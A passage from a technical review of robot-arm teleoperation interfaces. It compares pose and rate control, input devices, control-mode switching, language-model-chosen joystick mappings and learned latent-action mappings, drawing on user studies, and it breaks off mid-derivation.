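Software often converts both pose and rate input into velocity commands before sending them to the robot, so you can't tell from the command which kind of control is in use. With pose control, the robot stops when the operator's hand stops, whereas with rate control it stops when the handle returns to its rest position.

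Zhai and Milgram (1993) tested pose control and rate control, each with a free-moving device and with a handle that senses force without moving. People moved an object to a target in a virtual environment, using six degrees of freedom. They did much better with pose control on the free-moving device and rate control on the force-sensing handle than with the opposite pairings. In rate control, when the operator releases a force-sensing or spring-loaded handle, its signal returns to zero and the robot stops. With a free-moving device, the operator has to find the rest position again, and the robot creeps until they do.

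Rate control has no limit on distance, so a small handle can drive a very long arm. Frederick Kelly's *Local Position Control* gives the Space Shuttle's arm as an example. But position errors accumulate because the operator commands only velocity. Kelly considers this drift unacceptable for an industrial robot following a timed path. A person who can see the robot can correct the drift, but this takes attention.

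Zhai recommended free-moving devices when speed and quick learning matter most, and spring-loaded or force-sensing rate controllers for teleoperation, where fatigue and smooth, coordinated movement matter more. Zhai measured coordination by comparing the length of each person's path with the shortest possible path. People using the free-moving device took less direct paths but finished sooner, especially early in training. Most of the recent studies below lasted minutes, which favours the device that people learn faster.

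### The clutch

The reach of the operator's arm limits pose control. A clutch lets the operator disconnect from the robot, move back to a comfortable position and reconnect, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of the desk.

*Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026) describes a VR controller that does this. When the operator presses a button, the software records the positions of the operator's hand and the robot's hand, and from then on it uses only movement relative to those positions. Pulling the trigger records new reference positions without moving the robot. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested a gesture interface in which the robot follows the operator's hand while the hand is closed and stops following when it opens.

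The robot follows only the relative movement of the operator's hand, so it doesn't jump to match the hand's position when control begins. It can jump if the operator uses a leader arm or a glove that sends absolute joint angles.

### From hand to joints

When an operator commands the position of the robot's hand, software has to find joint angles that put the hand there. This is inverse kinematics. If $\phi(q)$ is the pose that results from joint angles $q$, and $y$ is the pose the operator wants, the software looks for

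$$q^* = \arg\min_q \|\phi(q) - y\|^2$$

An arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two one-metre links can reach a point one metre forward and one metre up in two ways. It can lay the first link flat and point the second straight up, or point the first straight up and lay the second flat. Both solutions are correct, but the robot must not switch between them mid-movement. The six numbers of a hand pose don't determine seven joint angles, so a seven-joint arm usually has infinitely many solutions and can swing its elbow while its hand stays still.

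The two-link arm has another problem when it is almost straight. Pulling the hand towards the shoulder at 1 cm a second requires the elbow to turn at 0.8° a second when it is bent by 90°, but at 33° a second when it is bent by only 2°. Engineers call the straight configuration a singularity, and near it even a slow hand movement can require the joints to exceed their speed limits. Leader arms avoid these failures because they send joint angles directly.

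The software also needs a definition of "forward". Wang and colleagues list the usual choices as directions relative to the robot's base, its hand or the camera. If the robot moves in a different direction on the screen from the operator's hand, the operator has to rotate the directions mentally, as in Argonne's tests with misaligned arms. Using the camera's directions removes this mismatch, but if the camera looks down at a table from an angle, pushing the device away drives the robot along the line of sight, towards the tabletop. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest that the software find the direction along the table that matches the operator's push on the screen, which keeps the robot at a constant height.

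### Fewer numbers or better ones

Workers who spray concrete onto tunnel walls usually drive each joint of the machine separately, while keeping the nozzle square to the wall and at the right distance. In *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks*, Mower, Merkt and colleagues (2019) used a laboratory version of this job to test which variables the operator should control. Twenty-one people used a gamepad to point a seven-joint arm at circular targets on a large screen. They had to work fast while keeping the arm perpendicular to the screen and 55 cm from it. Each person tried four control modes in random order and rated each mode's mental effort and ease of use from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the least effort or the easiest to use.

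| Mode | The person sets | The software sets | Mental effort | Overall ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint | Every joint | Nothing | 1.81 | 3.10 |
| Reduced joint | The joints nearer the base | The other joints, to keep the tool perpendicular | 3.29 | 4.24 |
| Full task | The tool's position (three numbers) and tilt (two) | All joint angles | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Reduced task | A point on the screen (two numbers) | Tilt, distance and all joint angles | 5.05 | 5.95 |

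Some targets were larger or further apart than others, so Mower and colleagues used Fitts' law to put them on one scale. The law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, says that the time to reach a target grows in proportion to an index of difficulty:

$$I_d = \log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ is its width. For a target 0.05 m wide at a distance of 0.375 m, the index is $\log_2 15$, or about 3.9 bits. A target twice as wide and twice as far away is equally difficult, and halving the width adds one bit. The index divided by the time taken is a measure of performance, so someone who reaches the 3.9-bit target in three seconds achieves 1.3 bits a second. The experiment used 17 combinations of width and distance, with indices from 1.3 to 5.9 bits.

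Of the four modes, people were fastest with reduced task control, and best at keeping the arm perpendicular and at the right distance. More surprisingly, they were faster and held the distance better with full task control than with reduced joint control, although they had more numbers to set. Ratings of mental effort for these two modes did not differ significantly. So it matters which numbers the person sets as well as how many. In the reduced joint mode, the software kept moving the wrist to compensate for what the person did with the other joints, so the arm often pointed somewhere unexpected. Some participants said the mode felt like the "worst of both worlds".

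Many participants felt that the controls were inverted, because in the full joint mode pushing a stick forward moved the pointing spot down the screen when they expected it to go up. Reversing that mapping might have improved the joint modes' results. In the reduced task mode, the software directly controlled the angle and distance on which Mower and colleagues scored people, so that mode's advantage on those two measures is not surprising. All the participants were novices, while a professional sprayer operator has years of practice with joint control. People who played video games at least every two weeks were faster in every mode, possibly because they were used to working two thumbsticks at once.

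The two-number mode also limits what an operator can correct. It needs a model of the wall, and it holds the nozzle at a constant distance from the wall. If the model is wrong and the nozzle is too close, the operator can move it across the wall but can't pull it back. Full task control would allow that correction, but it would take more mental effort.

### Comparing devices on the same tasks

*A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (Aoki and Itadera, 2026) compared a 3D mouse with a VR controller for operating a six-joint arm. In three-minute trials, 23 people pushed as many buttons as they could, or turned as many knobs as they could by 180°. Everyone first practised both tasks with both devices. Aoki and Itadera varied which device came first in the main session and tuned the devices so that similar inputs moved the robot at similar speeds.

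People pushed more buttons with the VR controller and turned more knobs with the 3D mouse. Cohen's *d*, the difference between means measured in standard deviations, was 0.96 for the buttons and 0.69 for the knobs. The knob analysis covers 20 people and excludes one who ran out of time and two who rubbed the sides of the knobs without really turning them. Turning a knob with the VR controller took large or repeated wrist movements, and people drifted off the axis. With the 3D mouse, they could hold a slight twist until the knob had turned.

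On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rated the workload for the knobs lower with the 3D mouse than with the VR controller, but the overall scores for the buttons did not differ significantly. The VR controller was more physically demanding, while the 3D mouse was more frustrating and left people less satisfied with their performance, so the differences largely cancelled out.

The 3D mouse did much worse in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Twenty-five people, most with little experience of robots, used both devices on two static tasks, which they could do in separate steps, and two dynamic tasks, which required one continuous movement. They had up to five attempts at each task.

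| Task | Successful attempts, VR controller | Successful attempts, 3D mouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
| Pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |

The differences were statistically significant on the dynamic tasks but not on the static ones. The arm has to accelerate suddenly to flip an object. The VR controller passed on a sharp turn of the wrist, whereas the 3D mouse smoothed it into a steady rotation. The VR controller's responsiveness also caused failures, because people pulling the paper often exceeded the robot's speed limit. With the 3D mouse, the arm often triggered its self-collision protection before it reached the paper.

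On a scale from 1 to 7, average workload was 2.87 with the VR controller and 3.91 with the 3D mouse, and 92% of participants preferred the VR controller. However, participants always used the VR controller first, for safety reasons. They may have been tired when they used the 3D mouse, although they had also already practised the tasks. The order probably can't explain why nobody managed a flip with the 3D mouse, but it makes the workload figures less reliable.

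Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study called rotation with the 3D mouse unpredictable, but in Aoki and Itadera's study it was the better device for turning knobs. A knob turns about one fixed axis, so the operator can hold the same twist throughout. In many other tasks the operator has to combine rotations about several axes, and Zhai cites evidence that people can't mentally break an orientation into separate rotations. Practice may also explain part of the difference, because Aoki and Itadera measured people who had already used both devices on the same tasks.

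### Guiding the arm by hand

If it is safe to touch the robot, the operator can move it by hand. The motors cancel the arm's weight, and the robot records its own joint angles. Vanc and colleagues compared this method with a gamepad and hand gestures. Eight people demonstrated three tasks, each with two or three starting layouts. The robot replayed each recorded movement at least three times, or once if the movement looked unsafe. The table gives the success rate of the replays and the average length of a demonstration.

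| Task | By hand | Gamepad | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0%, 17.4 s | 99.2%, 26.1 s | 92.7%, 38.2 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83.0%, 19.5 s | 80.3%, 39.2 s | 72.2%, 41.6 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1%, 24.0 s | 53.1%, 65.3 s | 48.8%, 74.8 s |

Guiding by hand was the fastest method on every task, and its advantage grew when people had to control the gripper's orientation, because with the gamepad they had to split each movement into separate shifts and turns. This hardly mattered for the peg, which they picked up from above with little rotation. The differences in success rate are less certain than the differences in time. Each success rate for the peg comes from about 16 demonstrations, so one bad demonstration lowers it by about six percentage points, and two could account for the gamepad's lead over hand guidance.

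On a scale from 1 to 7, average mental demand was 1.71 for hand guidance, 3.86 for the gamepad and 3.71 for gestures. The gamepad was the least physically demanding. All participants found hand guidance the easiest, but two preferred gestures overall. Guiding by hand makes the person responsible for the whole arm, so they can put the gripper in the right place but leave the elbow where it makes the next movement awkward.

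A person can't easily guide many small finger joints this way. Kim and colleagues' system, DexDirect, therefore splits the work between the operator's hands. The left hand moves a six-joint arm by a handle on its wrist, while the webcam tracks the right hand, which controls a robot hand with 13 motors. One person sets 19 numbers at once. Ten people compared DexDirect with two existing interfaces that control the arm by tracking, TeleDex with a smartphone and AnyTeleop with a depth camera. All three controlled the fingers the same way. The tasks were pulling a block from a Jenga tower, unplugging a USB connector, turning a platform to fetch a cube, erasing a word from a whiteboard and typing three letters. People had two minutes for each task, or three for Jenga.

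| Measure | DexDirect | TeleDex | AnyTeleop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 481 | 151 | 28 |
| Success rate, unplugging | 95% | 81% | 39% |
| Success rate, typing | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| Overall workload | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Physical demand | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.62 |

The workload score is the unweighted average of the six NASA-TLX ratings, and lower is better. DexDirect had lower mental demand than TeleDex (1.77 versus 3.19) but higher physical demand. With AnyTeleop, people struggled to judge how close the hand was to the whiteboard, and the robot's delay made them press the same key repeatedly.

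The advantage over AnyTeleop is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't identify its cause. Holding the robot removes the tracking delay and the need to translate directions, and it lets the operator feel contact. Kim and colleagues didn't test these effects separately. They also used their own reproduction of AnyTeleop's arm control, which may not perform as well as the original. DexDirect requires both of the operator's hands to control one robot arm and hand, so one person couldn't use it to control both arms of a two-handed robot at once.

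### Choosing a device for corrections

A VR controller seems better than a 3D mouse for reaching and quick movements, while a 3D mouse is better for a long, steady turn about one axis. Guiding by hand suits precise alignment and contact if the operator can stand next to the robot, and a gamepad is good enough for simple picks from above. None of the four 2026 studies tested a leader arm or a glove. Their sessions were also short, and the physical demands of holding a controller or pushing an arm could matter more over a full shift. *Hand Controllers for Teleoperation* (Brooks and Bejczy, 1985), a survey for NASA's space station programme, notes that people can keep up their maximum force only briefly but can sustain a quarter of it for much longer.

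Most of this research measured demonstrations or ordinary teleoperation, not interventions. Participants started with the robot at rest and controlled it throughout. An operator who corrects a policy may watch for several minutes, take over in the middle of a movement, steer for a few seconds and hand control back, so how quickly the operator can start matters more. Taking three seconds to pick up a controller would add little to a 65-second cable demonstration, but it could take longer than the correction.

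Zhai counts the ease of picking up a device as part of its usability, and suggests that this helped the computer mouse become standard even though a pen allows finer control. A 3D mouse stays on the desk. The operator has to hold a VR controller throughout the session or find it when something goes wrong. To guide the robot by hand, the operator has to reach a moving arm, and the arm has to stop resisting before they can push it. The results for demonstrations may therefore overstate how useful hand guidance would be for urgent corrections, though it could still work well once the robot has stopped.

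## Switching a small controller between groups of movements

An operator can drive every motion of a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick by controlling two motions at a time and switching between pairs. Each group of motions is called a control mode, and modes are still the standard way to steer wheelchair-mounted arms. With enough switching, the operator can make almost any correction, but has to find the right mode first.

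### Counting the switches

Six numbers describe the hand's pose, and the gripper adds a seventh. A device with $d$ axes therefore needs at least $\lceil 7/d \rceil$ modes, which is four for a two-axis joystick and three if the stick also twists. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes a headrest with three switches that needs seven modes. One switch steps through the modes, and the other two move the arm in opposite directions along the selected dimension.

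A two-axis joystick could have the following modes, which add a gripper mode to the grouping that Losey and colleagues describe.

| Mode | What the stick's two axes control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Position in the horizontal plane |
| 2 | Height, and turning about the vertical axis |
| 3 | The two directions of tilt |
| 4 | Opening and closing the gripper (one axis) |

The five settings for cutting and stabbing a piece of tofu are then:

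1. In mode 1, move the fork over the tofu.
2. In mode 3, tilt the fork for cutting.
3. In mode 2, lower it through the tofu.
4. In mode 3, turn it upright again.
5. In mode 2, stab the piece and lift it.

This takes four switches. Often a single button steps through the modes in a fixed order, so the four switches take nine presses. If the fork comes down slightly to one side, correcting it means going from mode 2 to mode 1 and back, which adds two switches and four presses. The two-handed robot with 54 numbers per action would need 27 modes, and moving from one to another would take 13.5 presses on average.

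Designers can also group movements by task. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes people using a mouth-operated controller to drive four-legged robots with nine degrees of freedom. One mode is for tabletop work, another is for work near the floor, and a third makes the robot walk.

### What a switch costs

For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed three people who used a robot arm at home every day. These users found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and they often gave up on tasks such as eating and relied on their caregivers. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take 45 minutes.

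To measure how much time switching takes, Herlant and colleagues asked six people without disabilities to dial a phone number, pour water and unscrew a jar using a three-axis joystick with three modes. Switching took up 17.4% of their time. This figure includes all the time the joystick was still before and after a switch, so some of it is probably planning that people would have needed anyway. Even if switching took no time at all, a 100-second task would still take about 83 seconds.

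The average switch took 1 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the modes involved. People did not get significantly faster over half an hour and more than 100 switches.

Modes also cause mode errors, in which the operator gives the right command in the wrong mode. The interface in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* tries to prevent these errors by drawing different graphics over the camera picture in each mode. On the arm that Herlant and colleagues studied, the only sign of the current mode was a pattern of four small lights.

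Some movements are hard in any single mode. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a two-axis joystick with four modes on 12 wheelchair users who were new to robot arms. With manual control, participants opened a cabinet door within five minutes in 39% of attempts, but they succeeded more than 90% of the time in every other part of that task. A door handle moves along an arc, so the gripper has to move and turn at the same time. Several participants avoided the wrist mode and tried to open the door without turning the gripper, and the door often bounced back.

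### Switching at the fastest moment

Herlant and colleagues then used a simulated robot on a flat map to try to predict when people would switch modes. One mode moved the robot horizontally and the other moved it vertically. When each switch caused a delay, some people took a longer route around the obstacles to avoid switching.

If a key press takes 0.3 seconds and switching modes takes 2 seconds, a diagonal tunnel that needs ten presses and nine switches takes 21 seconds, while a detour of 30 presses and one switch takes 11. Herlant and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, to compare the fastest routes from every position in both modes. This divided the map into regions where one mode or the other led to the goal sooner. On three maps, people were already in the faster mode 93%, 73% and 91% of the time.

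In the final experiment, the robot changed mode by itself when it entered a new region. The 13 participants preferred this to switching manually, but they were no faster. Herlant and colleagues were not surprised, because the algorithm switched at about the same moments as people did.

This method works only if the goal is known, and the amount of calculation grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. With 100 positions along each axis, there are 20,000 combinations to check for two dimensions and two modes, and three trillion for six dimensions and three modes.

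### Point and Go

*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the switching to the operator and changes what each mode controls. Its joystick tilts along two axes and also twists, so one mode can handle translation and another rotation. In the ordinary version, which the paper calls Cartesian, the translation axes are fixed to the robot's base. If the table stands at an angle to the base, the operator has to combine two axes to move along its edge.

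The translation mode in Point and Go works as follows:

1. The software takes the direction in which the gripper points and flattens it onto the horizontal plane. If that direction is $(p_x, p_y, p_z)$, "forward" becomes $(p_x, p_y, 0)$, scaled to length one.
2. Tilting the stick forward or back moves the gripper along this line.
3. Tilting it left or right sweeps the gripper sideways from the wrist, which also turns the forward direction.
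4. Twisting the stick raises or lowers the gripper.

An operator who pushes forward and sideways at once steers the arm along a curve. If the wrist moves forward at 10 cm a second while turning at 20° a second, it follows an arc with a radius of 29 cm, the kind of motion used to open a cabinet door. But the operator can no longer move the gripper straight sideways. A small sweep is nearly straight, but a larger shift also requires a correction forwards or backwards.

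The rotation mode uses pose control instead of rate control:

1. When the operator enters the mode, the software records the gripper's current orientation as its home.
2. Tilting the stick turns the gripper up, down, left or right by up to 45° from home, and the gripper holds that angle as long as the stick stays put.
3. If the operator releases the stick, the gripper returns to its home orientation, which undoes the movement.
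4. To keep the new orientation, the operator leaves the mode with the stick still tilted.

A 100° turn therefore requires entering the mode three times. The axis for tilting up and down also stays level no matter how the gripper has rolled, so the same push always has the same effect.

Two preliminary tests with 11 people without disabilities, aged 22 to 28, examined these changes separately. Aiming a laser pointer took 10.1 seconds with ordinary rotation, 5.9 with the new axes and rate control, and 4.5 with the new axes and pose control, so most of the gain came from the axes. Moving the gripper between two posts took 12.5 seconds with the new translation mode alone and 33.6 seconds with both ordinary modes.

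The same people then used a seven-joint arm to do three kitchen tasks. The comparison included a learned mapping, in which a neural network turns two joystick axes into movements of the whole arm, so there are no modes to switch.

| Measure | Point and Go | Ordinary modes | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a banana to a bowl | 62.9 s | 106.9 s | 51.2 s |
| Fetching and pouring cereal | 107.0 s | 135.9 s | 145.8 s |
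| Opening a cabinet | 60.4 s | 93.0 s | 183.5 s |
| Average time | 76.8 s | 111.9 s | 126.8 s |
| Average mode switches | 7.4 | 11.1 | – |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.9 | 52.1 | 57.2 |

Point and Go was significantly faster on average than both alternatives, and it imposed a significantly lower workload than the learned mapping. On the banana task, the simplest of the three, Point and Go did not differ significantly from the learned mapping on any measure. The learned mapping did badly when people had to make precise corrections, probably because two axes did not give them enough control.

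Tasks took 35 seconds less with Point and Go than with ordinary modes, but needed only 3.7 fewer switches. At about two seconds each, those switches account for only about seven of the 35 seconds. People also paused less often (31 times, compared with 53), so better axes seem to have helped them even when they weren't switching.

The benefit of the undo feature is less clear, because participants did not rate mistakes as significantly easier to undo than with ordinary modes. Wang and colleagues note that participants' physical abilities may have favoured pose control in the laser test. Someone with weak hands might struggle to hold a stick at an angle while pressing a button.

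Point and Go had another limit in pouring, where people needed 14.6 switches, almost as many as the 17.1 they needed with ordinary modes. Once the gripper holds a cereal box, the operator cares about the direction of the box's opening, but the controls are still aligned with the gripper.

### Letting a language model choose

Software that knows the task could choose different axes for pouring and for grasping. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the large language model GPT-4o to do this for a two-axis joystick and a seven-joint arm. Each direction of the stick has its own list of possible movements. "Up" can mean move forward, move up, tilt up or open the gripper, and "left" can mean move, turn or roll left. Up and down have four options each, and left and right have three each, which makes 144 possible mappings.

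1. At the start of the task, and whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, the software describes the scene in words, for example that the bottle is below the arm and to its left.
2. The language model estimates how likely each movement is to be useful next.
3. The software assigns the likeliest movement to each direction of the stick. If the user has just made that movement, it assigns the second likeliest instead, provided that its probability is above 0.2.
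4. A screen shows the four current movements and highlights any that have changed.
5. If one is wrong, the user presses a button to change that direction only.
6. The software saves the correction with a description of the scene. A second language model turns all the saved corrections into general rules, such as "roll left or right to pour", and the software adds them to the first model's instructions.

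Ten people aged 21 to 25 opened a bottle and poured from it, and put a book on a shelf. They did each task three times, with the objects in different places. Between the first and third trials, manual switches fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for pouring and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. By the third trial, people made 45% fewer switches for pouring and 60% fewer for the book than with a version that did not learn from corrections, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. Compared with ordinary fixed groups, they made 71% and 64% fewer.

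These counts leave out the automatic switches, each of which requires a 1.5-second pause, nearly as long as many of the manual switches that Herlant and colleagues timed. Tao and colleagues did not analyse completion time, so it is unclear whether LAMS saves time. They also did not use the NASA-TLX, but more participants chose LAMS as the least mentally demanding method than chose any other. *HATS* (2026) raises the speed and reliability of language models as general concerns in live teleoperation, and notes that LAMS works with only one arm.

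Rotation was again the hardest part. LAMS offered tilting up or down in 80% of the cases where the user needed it, but rolling in only 50% and turning left or right in 40%. Some participants preferred fixed groups because they had memorised the best sequence of switches.

### When the controls change unexpectedly

An automatic switch can cause a mode error even when the operator remembers the last mode correctly. If "left" changes from moving the gripper to rolling it, someone who means to push a full cup away from the table's edge may tip it over. In Herlant and colleagues' experiment, the first automatic switch visibly surprised many participants, though nearly all soon came to prefer automatic switching. LAMS does not change the controls in the middle of a movement, but someone who stops to look at the scene may find that the mapping has changed when they resume.

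Fewer switches don't necessarily make control easier. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) summarises an earlier virtual reality experiment in which changing mappings reduced the number of switches but didn't reduce time or workload. Participants found the next mapping hard to predict and the suggested movements hard to understand.

*In Time and Space* (Pascher, Kronhardt et al., 2023) tested a single-axis control that showed each suggested movement as an arrow next to the current one and switched to it only when the user pressed a button. The 24 participants took about 17 seconds to pick up and place a block, compared with 31 seconds with ordinary modes, and their workload fell from 34 to 23 out of 100. A script that already knew the target generated the suggestions, so a real system that sometimes makes wrong suggestions would probably help less.

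In one version, a sound and a vibration signaled each new suggestion, and many people simply accepted it. One participant tried working with closed eyes and found it went surprisingly well. Another did not know what to do when something went wrong, having forgotten that there were other options. Relying on the suggestions this way is a serious drawback if the operator's job is to notice the machine's mistakes.

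A different safeguard is to switch only on request, as in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, where the user presses a separate button to ask for help. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) found signs of conflict over control when both the operator and the software could switch a mobile robot between manual and autonomous driving. People took longer when the software switched more often, though it may also have switched more often when they were already struggling.

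*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) tested changing mappings on a real robot arm with 24 wheelchair users, most of whom had limited use of their arms and hands. After a short training session, all of them fetched an object from a shelf. The study did not compare these mappings with ordinary modes, and the software knew the objects' starting positions.

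People in all these studies used the controls continuously, so they had time to learn when the mapping would change. An operator who has watched a policy for ten minutes and suddenly needs to intervene hasn't had that practice. Starting every intervention in the same mode might be safer, even if another mode would suit the correction better.

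## Learning a small set of controls from data

With a learned mapping, the operator doesn't have to search for the right mode but has fewer movements to choose from. Software finds patterns of joint movement in recordings of the task, and two joystick axes then move all the arm's joints at once along those patterns. This works only if the useful movements follow a few patterns, and some of the evidence that they do comes from studies of the human hand.

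### Patterns in the human hand

In 1998, Santello, Flanders and Soechting asked people to shape one hand as if grasping each of 57 imagined objects, and measured 15 joint angles. Two patterns accounted for more than 80% of the variance in posture, according to *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation*. In the pattern that accounted for more of the variance, several finger joints bend and straighten together. Researchers call such patterns hand synergies.

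Researchers usually find these controls with principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each posture as a point in a 15-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first.

Two patterns can explain 80% of the variance without reproducing 80% of the postures. If joints typically sit 20° from their average angles, the remaining 20% of the variance leaves a typical error of 20° × √0.2, or about 9°. An error of that size at the base of an 8 cm finger moves the fingertip by more than a centimetre.

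Two patterns also explain less of the variance when the hand performs more complex tasks. According to *Neural bases of hand synergies*, the 1998 experiment used imagined objects to isolate how people plan a grasp, because a real object also pushes the fingers into shape. Later work with real objects revealed more patterns. *Postural Hand Synergies during Environmental Constraint Exploitation* similarly found that the weaker patterns mattered more while the hand was touching its surroundings. In *Analysis of Hand and Wrist Postural Synergies in Tolerance Grasping*, explaining 80% of the variance required four patterns for 15 hand angles, and six when the researchers added the wrist. In *The statistics of natural hand movements*, people wore a recording device during their daily routine, and the first two patterns explained 60% of the variance in joint velocities.

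People also differ from one another. In *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality*, two patterns explained 79% of the variance when the researchers analysed each person separately, but less than 65% in their earlier analysis of everyone together. West and Hogan (2025) note in *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach and grasp and functional object manipulation* that most of this research covers simple grasping, not tool use. Two controls may be enough to close a hand around a bottle but not to unscrew its cap.

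### One matrix for every position

For a robot arm, PCA usually works on joint velocities. Someone steers the arm through a task while software records the seven velocities at each moment. The first two principal components become the columns of a matrix $B$, and the joystick input $u$ commands the action $a = Bu$. Here is an invented example in which the operator pushes the stick halfway along one axis and slightly backwards along the other:

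$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.7\\ 0.7 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0\\ -0.7 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0\\ 0.1 & -0.7\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.5\\ -0.2\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} -0.09\\ 0.33\\ 0\\ -0.37\\ 0\\ 0.19\\ 0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The result is in radians per second. Two numbers move four joints together. The stick can't move the other three joints because they never moved in the imaginary demonstrations, so the operator can't roll the fork if that motion depends on the seventh joint.

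The matrix also stays the same wherever the arm is. In *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators*, Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2023) asked 13 people to push small objects off a table and to move a bottle from one place to another. PCA worked well for clearing the table but was unreliable for the bottle. Reaching for the bottle and carrying it took different movements, and two fixed patterns had to cover both.

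### Latent actions

Losey and colleagues replace the fixed matrix with a neural network that takes the situation into account. They call its low-dimensional input a latent action, and build the mapping as follows:

1. A caregiver guides the arm through some tasks by hand, or the user steers it with ordinary modes. The software records pairs $(c, a)$, where $a$ is the arm's action and $c$ is the context, such as the joint angles and the positions of objects.
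2. An encoder network compresses each pair into a latent action $z$, which has two numbers for a two-axis joystick.
3. A decoder network $\phi$ receives $z$ and $c$ and tries to reconstruct all seven numbers of the original action. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error.
4. The designers then remove the encoder, and the joystick supplies $z$.

The action that the person commands is now

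$$a_h = \phi(z, c)$$

Pushing the joystick to the right might move the fork towards the tofu when the fork is far from the plate, but cut the tofu when the fork is above it. Nobody assigns these meanings, and many latent actions don't correspond to anything as simple as "cut".

Losey and colleagues list four properties that make such a mapping usable:

- Conditioning means that the effect of an input depends on the context.
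- Controllability means that some series of inputs can take the arm from any state in the demonstrations to any other.
- Consistency means that the same input has a similar effect in nearby states.
- Scalability means that a larger input causes a larger movement.

The decoder has the first property by design, and reducing the reconstruction error encourages the second. The other two are harder to enforce. One version of the training adds a penalty that keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a bell curve centered at zero, which discourages abrupt changes but doesn't rule them out.

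In simulation, conditioning on the context reduced error the most. When a five-joint arm traced a wave with a single input, an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) had 98% of PCA's reconstruction error without the context and 1.4% with it. Nearly all the improvement in this task therefore came from letting the patterns change as the arm moved, rather than from using curved patterns instead of straight ones. When two five-joint arms rotated a box between them, again with one input, the autoencoder had 29% of PCA's error without the context and 0.65% with it.

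### Agreeing on directions

Training doesn't determine which way the user must push the stick for each movement. One person may expect pushing right to cut the tofu, while another may expect it to stab. Losey and colleagues add an alignment model, $z = f(u, c)$, between the joystick and the decoder. The robot shows the user some movements, and for each one the user gives the joystick input they would expect to produce it.

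Few people would label hundreds of movements, so the training also uses three expectations that most people share. Pushing the stick twice as far should move the gripper twice as far, the opposite push should bring it back, and the same push should do roughly the same thing in nearby positions. In simulation, ten labelled movements plus these expectations worked almost as well as 1,000 labelled movements.

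### Trials with users

Losey and colleagues ran four studies with non-disabled adults, who used a joystick to control a seven-joint arm.

| Task | People | Compared with | Outcome for latent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a fork over one of three marshmallows | 10 | Earlier recordings of 24 other people using modes, with and without robot assistance | Correct in 44 of 50 trials, and faster than the best assisted method |
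| Making a mock apple pie | 11 | Two joysticks and two modes | Faster, with less joystick input |
| Cutting tofu and assembling a dessert | 10 | Ordinary controls, and each method with and without robot assistance | Fastest when combined with assistance |
| Avoiding an obstacle, pouring, and reaching then pouring | 10 | Latent actions with no alignment, or with alignment from labels alone | Faster and preferred when alignment also used the shared expectations |

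The apple pie study is the best test of latent actions by themselves, because the same people used both methods and the robot gave no assistance. People found the latent actions easier but showed no clear preference for them. The decoder learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations, and none of the four studies used more than 20 minutes. The marshmallow result is weaker evidence because it compares different groups of people.

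In the fourth study, some people got stuck when the alignment model learned from labels alone, because no joystick input produced the direction they wanted.

Two disabled men, aged 28 and 42, then tried the system. Both needed assistance with eating and had used robot arms for two or three years. They controlled the arm from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, with an on-screen joystick and live video from two cameras. The dessert took each of them more than five minutes with ordinary controls and less than two minutes with latent actions. But the robot also helped them move towards the food they most likely wanted, and it did this only in the latent-action trials, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the mapping.

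One user said that latent actions were "a little bit confusing" at first but became very intuitive after a minute or two. Although that is a short time to learn a new way to eat, it would be a long time for an operator who has to stop a robot from knocking over a glass.

### Reversing the stick to undo a movement

When people push a joystick too far, they naturally pull it back. Nothing in an ordinary neural decoder guarantees that this will undo the movement. Przystupa and colleagues propose a state-conditioned linear map, in which a network reads the arm's joint angles $q$ and outputs a new 7-by-2 matrix $H(q)$ for each position:

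$$a = H(q)\,u$$

At any instant this works like the PCA matrix. Half the push gives half the speed, no push gives no movement, and the opposite push gives the opposite velocities. The last property, $f(-u) = -f(u)$, makes the function odd. The autoencoder in the experiments wasn't odd because its layers added constants to the signal, which could also make the arm move when nobody was touching the stick.

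Reversal is still imperfect, because the matrix changes as the arm moves. Suppose one step takes the arm from $q_0$ to $q_1 = q_0 + H(q_0)u$, and the opposite input then takes it to $q_2 = q_1 - H(q_1)u$. The distance left over is

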